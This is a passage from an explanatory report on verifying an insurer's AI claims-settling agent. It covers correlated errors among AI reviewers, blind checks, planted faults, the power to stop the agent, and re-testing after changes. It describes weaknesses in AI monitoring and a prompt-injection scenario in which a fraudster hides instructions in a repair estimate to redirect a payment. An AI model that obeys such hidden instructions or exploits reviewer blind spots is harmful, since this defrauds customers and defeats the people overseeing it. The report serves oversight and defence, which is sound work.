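But if a condition has no owner, nobody may check it, as happened with the payment limit. Naming an owner also doesn't stop anyone else from checking. The insurer can name different owners for different conditions and give each a deputy. Where one mistake could do great damage, it can add a second safeguard that works differently. For example, its bank could refuse any payment above $5,000 from the account the agent uses, which would protect the insurer even if the payments manager tested carelessly. Adding a second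 safeguard for all six conditions would be expensive and probably unnecessary.

The objection is strongest when the owner of a check also fixes the problems it finds. The safety lead in the experiments could rewrite any part of the program and then judge its own repair. In a company, somebody else should rerun the test after the repair. It may also help to put the check's owner outside the normal chain of command. In a third set of tasks, Srinivasan and colleagues had agents write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. When the agents ran on Opus 4.1, teams with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical proposals than a single agent did.

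### Tracing the evidence (step 3)

Each verifier spends a few hours listing the documents, data and test systems it used and who supplied them. The insurer then looks for suppliers named more than once.

In the example, the evaluator's test of payment amounts and the risk team's test of equal treatment both use a file of old claims from the integrator. The file originally held 2,000 claims, but the integrator removed 300 that would not load because their photographs were missing, so nobody knows what the agent does when a photograph is missing. Both reports give the same odd total of 1,700 claims, which suggests that they used the same file. The insurer can accept the gap or have the risk team draw its own sample from the claims database. A new sample would take another week, because personal details must be removed, but it is worth doing because customers often forget to send photographs.

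Checking the records behind a finished report can also help. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues on hidden flaws in research done by AI systems. Audits based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 81.5 per cent when auditors had the records of how the work was done.

Some shared dependencies are visible only from outside the company. Imsirovic warned the NAIC that many insurers may depend on the same models and vendors, so one weakness could affect them all at once, while each insurer sees only its own dependence. A regulator can spot the overlap by asking every insurer which model it uses.

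### AI reviewers that make the same mistakes

The insurer's agent will settle 50,000 claims a year, far more than the risk team can read, so the team plans to have a second AI system review every settlement. The cheapest option is another copy of the same model, but wording that leads one copy to misread a policy will probably mislead the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this problem when models graded other models' answers. The grading models overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. In some cases, they overrated models from the same company even more.

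Choosing a model from another developer helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If their errors had been independent, it would have been unlikely for even one of the 1,000 items to fool all nine models. In fact, 51 did. A standard formula converts *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r* into an equivalent number of independent judges:

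*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, but that doesn't explain why the models made so many of them together.

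Better models can share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim asked models to pick the better of two answers. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adjusted for this overlap, the three counted as about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker, openly available models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's count from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But a majority vote of the original three was slightly more accurate than the mixed panel of eleven, so more independence does not guarantee more accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

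Experiments in which reviewers search for errors are more encouraging. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by one AI model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model together found 56.7 per cent. But two reviews by the strongest outside model were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from the outside model's ability rather than its independence. A cheaper outside model was no better than the original one.

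Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71 and the worst found 30, while all of them together found 93. If the reviewers had missed errors independently, together they would probably have found all 100. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

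These results can be reconciled by looking at how the experimenters combined the reviews. A majority vote discards findings that only one model made, whereas pooling keeps them. Pooling also keeps every false alarm, so an insurer that pools five reviewers' findings may have to investigate many good settlements. Litvak did not measure false alarms.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) had ten models judge finished pieces of software. Seven accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong ones. The other three were stricter but raised many false alarms, rejecting 41 to 58 per cent of the correct ones.

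A reviewer with permission to make changes can also introduce errors. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 revised programs written by OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5, repairing 26 that had failed and breaking 5 that had worked. When the models swapped roles, Codex repaired 3 and broke 13.

For the insurer, this suggests using a capable model from another developer and letting it flag settlements but not change them. An ordinary program can check sums and policy limits without sharing the models' misreadings, and human handlers can review a sample. The AI review is cheap, since the best model in Litvak's test cost about four cents for each error it caught.

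### Written limits and blind checks (steps 4 and 5)

Each party now writes a page on what it did and did not check. The evaluator, for example, writes that it tested 1,700 old claims on a copy of the agent, did not test the payment limit and relied on the developer for the model version. A fixed form listing all six conditions is better than the insurer letting each party write this in its own way, because the form makes any omission visible. Readers are bad at noticing what is missing, as are the AI reviewers in Litvak's test.

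Lawyers may turn these pages into general disclaimers that protect the writer without informing the reader. This has probably happened if the same paragraph appears in two years' reports even though the system has changed. Readers can also mistake a limited statement for approval, as Wirecard encouraged them to do with KPMG's report. Insurance regulators in 12 American states are testing a standard questionnaire about insurers' use of AI. The questionnaire is not a certification or a rating, as PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) points out, so an insurer that has completed it should not tell customers that the regulator has approved its agent.

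In a blind check, a human handler settles a claim without seeing the agent's decision, and a colleague compares the two results. If this takes 30 minutes, and reading and approving the agent's decision takes six, then checking 100 claims a month takes 50 hours instead of 10. The insurer might do 20 blind checks a month on claims above $3,000 and let handlers see the agent's decision on the rest. Evidence from people is mixed on whether blind checking catches more, so the insurer should compare the two groups. If handlers disagree with the agent on 15 per cent of the blind claims but only 2 per cent of similar claims where they saw its decision, they are probably deferring to it.

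Hiding the first result from an AI reviewer is easy, because the reviewer can start in a new conversation, though the gain may be small. Song found no significant difference between reviews in a new conversation and reviews in the conversation that produced the work. But Song also mentions a small earlier trial in which AI reviewers that saw the previous reviewer's conclusions only confirmed them.

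### Planting faults (step 6)

The risk team invents 20 faulty settlements and mixes them into the work that human handlers review. In one, the agent has supposedly paid twice for the same floor. In another, it has accepted a repair estimate for a different address. A colleague keeps a list of the invented settlements and makes sure no money is paid out on them.

The handlers catch 14 of the 20 faults, or 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 46 to 88 per cent. Catching 140 out of 200 would narrow the interval to about 63 to 76 per cent, but inventing 200 believable faults would take ten times as much work.

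The overall catch rate can also hide a weakness. Suppose ten of the faults were wrong sums and ten were missing documents, and the handlers caught all the wrong sums but only four of the missing documents. The insurer would learn more from the difference between the two kinds of fault than from the overall 70 per cent, though ten faults of each kind allow only a rough estimate.

The planted faults need to be hard enough to find. Litvak discarded a first set because the models found nearly all of them, and made harder ones partly by deleting text. Putting only one fault in each claim is also safer, in case an obvious fault distracts from a subtle one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested for this effect in papers with four planted errors each. Reviewers found an error 4.9 percentage points less often when the worst of the other three was blatant rather than clear, but the difference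 was not statistically significant.

A catch rate applies only to the claims somebody reviews. Suppose the agent gets 2 per cent of its 50,000 settlements wrong, or 1,000 a year, and the handlers review one settlement in ten. They will see about 100 of the wrong settlements and catch 70. The other 930 will go uncorrected unless the AI reviewer flags them or the insurer works out what caused the 70 and searches for similar cases.

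The handlers may learn to recognise planted claims, for instance because the invented customers have no earlier correspondence. If the handlers catch 90 per cent of planted faults but customers' complaints keep revealing errors they approved, the planted claims have become too easy to spot.

### Warnings and the power to stop (step 7)

In the example, the integrator hired the evaluator, so any warning about the integrator's work would go to the integrator first. The insurer takes over the contract and lets the evaluator write directly to the chair of the board's risk committee, and to the regulator if customers are in serious danger. This mainly takes lawyers' time, because the parties have to agree in advance what confidential information a warning may contain. Wirecard had a similar conflict of interest, because its management board commissioned and later ended the inquiry into allegations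 about its own members.

The insurer also names the head of claims as the person who can stop the agent, with a deputy for nights and weekends. Neither needs permission from the executive who sponsored the project. A complete stop would leave customers waiting for repairs, so people may hesitate to order one. Sending all new claims to human handlers is slower and more expensive than using the agent, but it is easier to order when the evidence is uncertain.

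Imsirovic told the NAIC that when he asks insurers about governance, they most consistently answer that a human is "in the loop". Better evidence would be a case in which somebody challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. If there has been no such case, the insurer can hold a drill. The integrator verified on a weekday morning that the payments could be stopped in ten minutes. When the risk team tries it on a Friday evening, it takes 50 minutes, because the only person with the password is an engineer at the integrator who has gone home.

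Warnings help more when they identify what went wrong. Cuadron and Gupta gave AI agents chains of 20 programming jobs, each built on the last. With no outside feedback, the agents completed 51 per cent of the chains. One message after each failed job, stating only that it had failed, raised this to 59 per cent. In a separate experiment, naming the failed test once helped about as much as rejecting the work three times without explanation. When one agent delegates work to others, Cuadron and Gupta advise sending the warning directly to the agent that did the work. Wrongly rejecting one in ten correct jobs lowered the completion rate by at most 2 percentage points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit of the warnings.

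### Checking again after a change (step 8)

Repeating every check each month would be expensive, and the insurer could still miss a change made the day after a check. Imsirovic recommended deciding in advance which changes call for new tests. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that an auditor state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of its assumptions no longer holds.

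A change of model is the obvious reason to repeat the checks, but a system can also change a great deal while its model stays the same. According to Imsirovic, Britain's AI Security Institute gave models ten times the computing budget in simulated cyberattacks, and their performance improved by 59 per cent without retraining. He concluded that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment.

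Suppose the integrator gives the insurer's agent a tool for updating customers' bank details. The model, the instructions and the payment limit stay the same, but a fraudster who hides instructions in a repair estimate might now redirect a genuine payment. The insurer has to add a condition, name a verifier for it and repeat the tests that use hidden instructions, but it doesn't need to repeat the test of equal treatment.

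Repair firms may next start using their own AI agents to send estimates and negotiate prices. The insurer would then control only one side of the conversation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, warns that such interactions can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. The insurer would need to agree rules with the repair firms, for example on who keeps the records and who investigates a wrong payment.

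Delaying a check makes mistakes harder to undo. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains of coding jobs, a job built on faulty code failed about twice as often as one built on sound code, and the agents rarely went back to find the original mistake. The insurer faces the same problem if it uses this year's settlements as examples for next year's agent.

Unannounced changes are the hardest to catch. The insurer's contracts should require the developer and the integrator to give notice of updates, though Imsirovic said such terms can be hard to get. As a fallback, the risk team can run the same 50 test claims through the live agent every week. If the payments suddenly differ and nobody has reported a change, the team should call the integrator that day.
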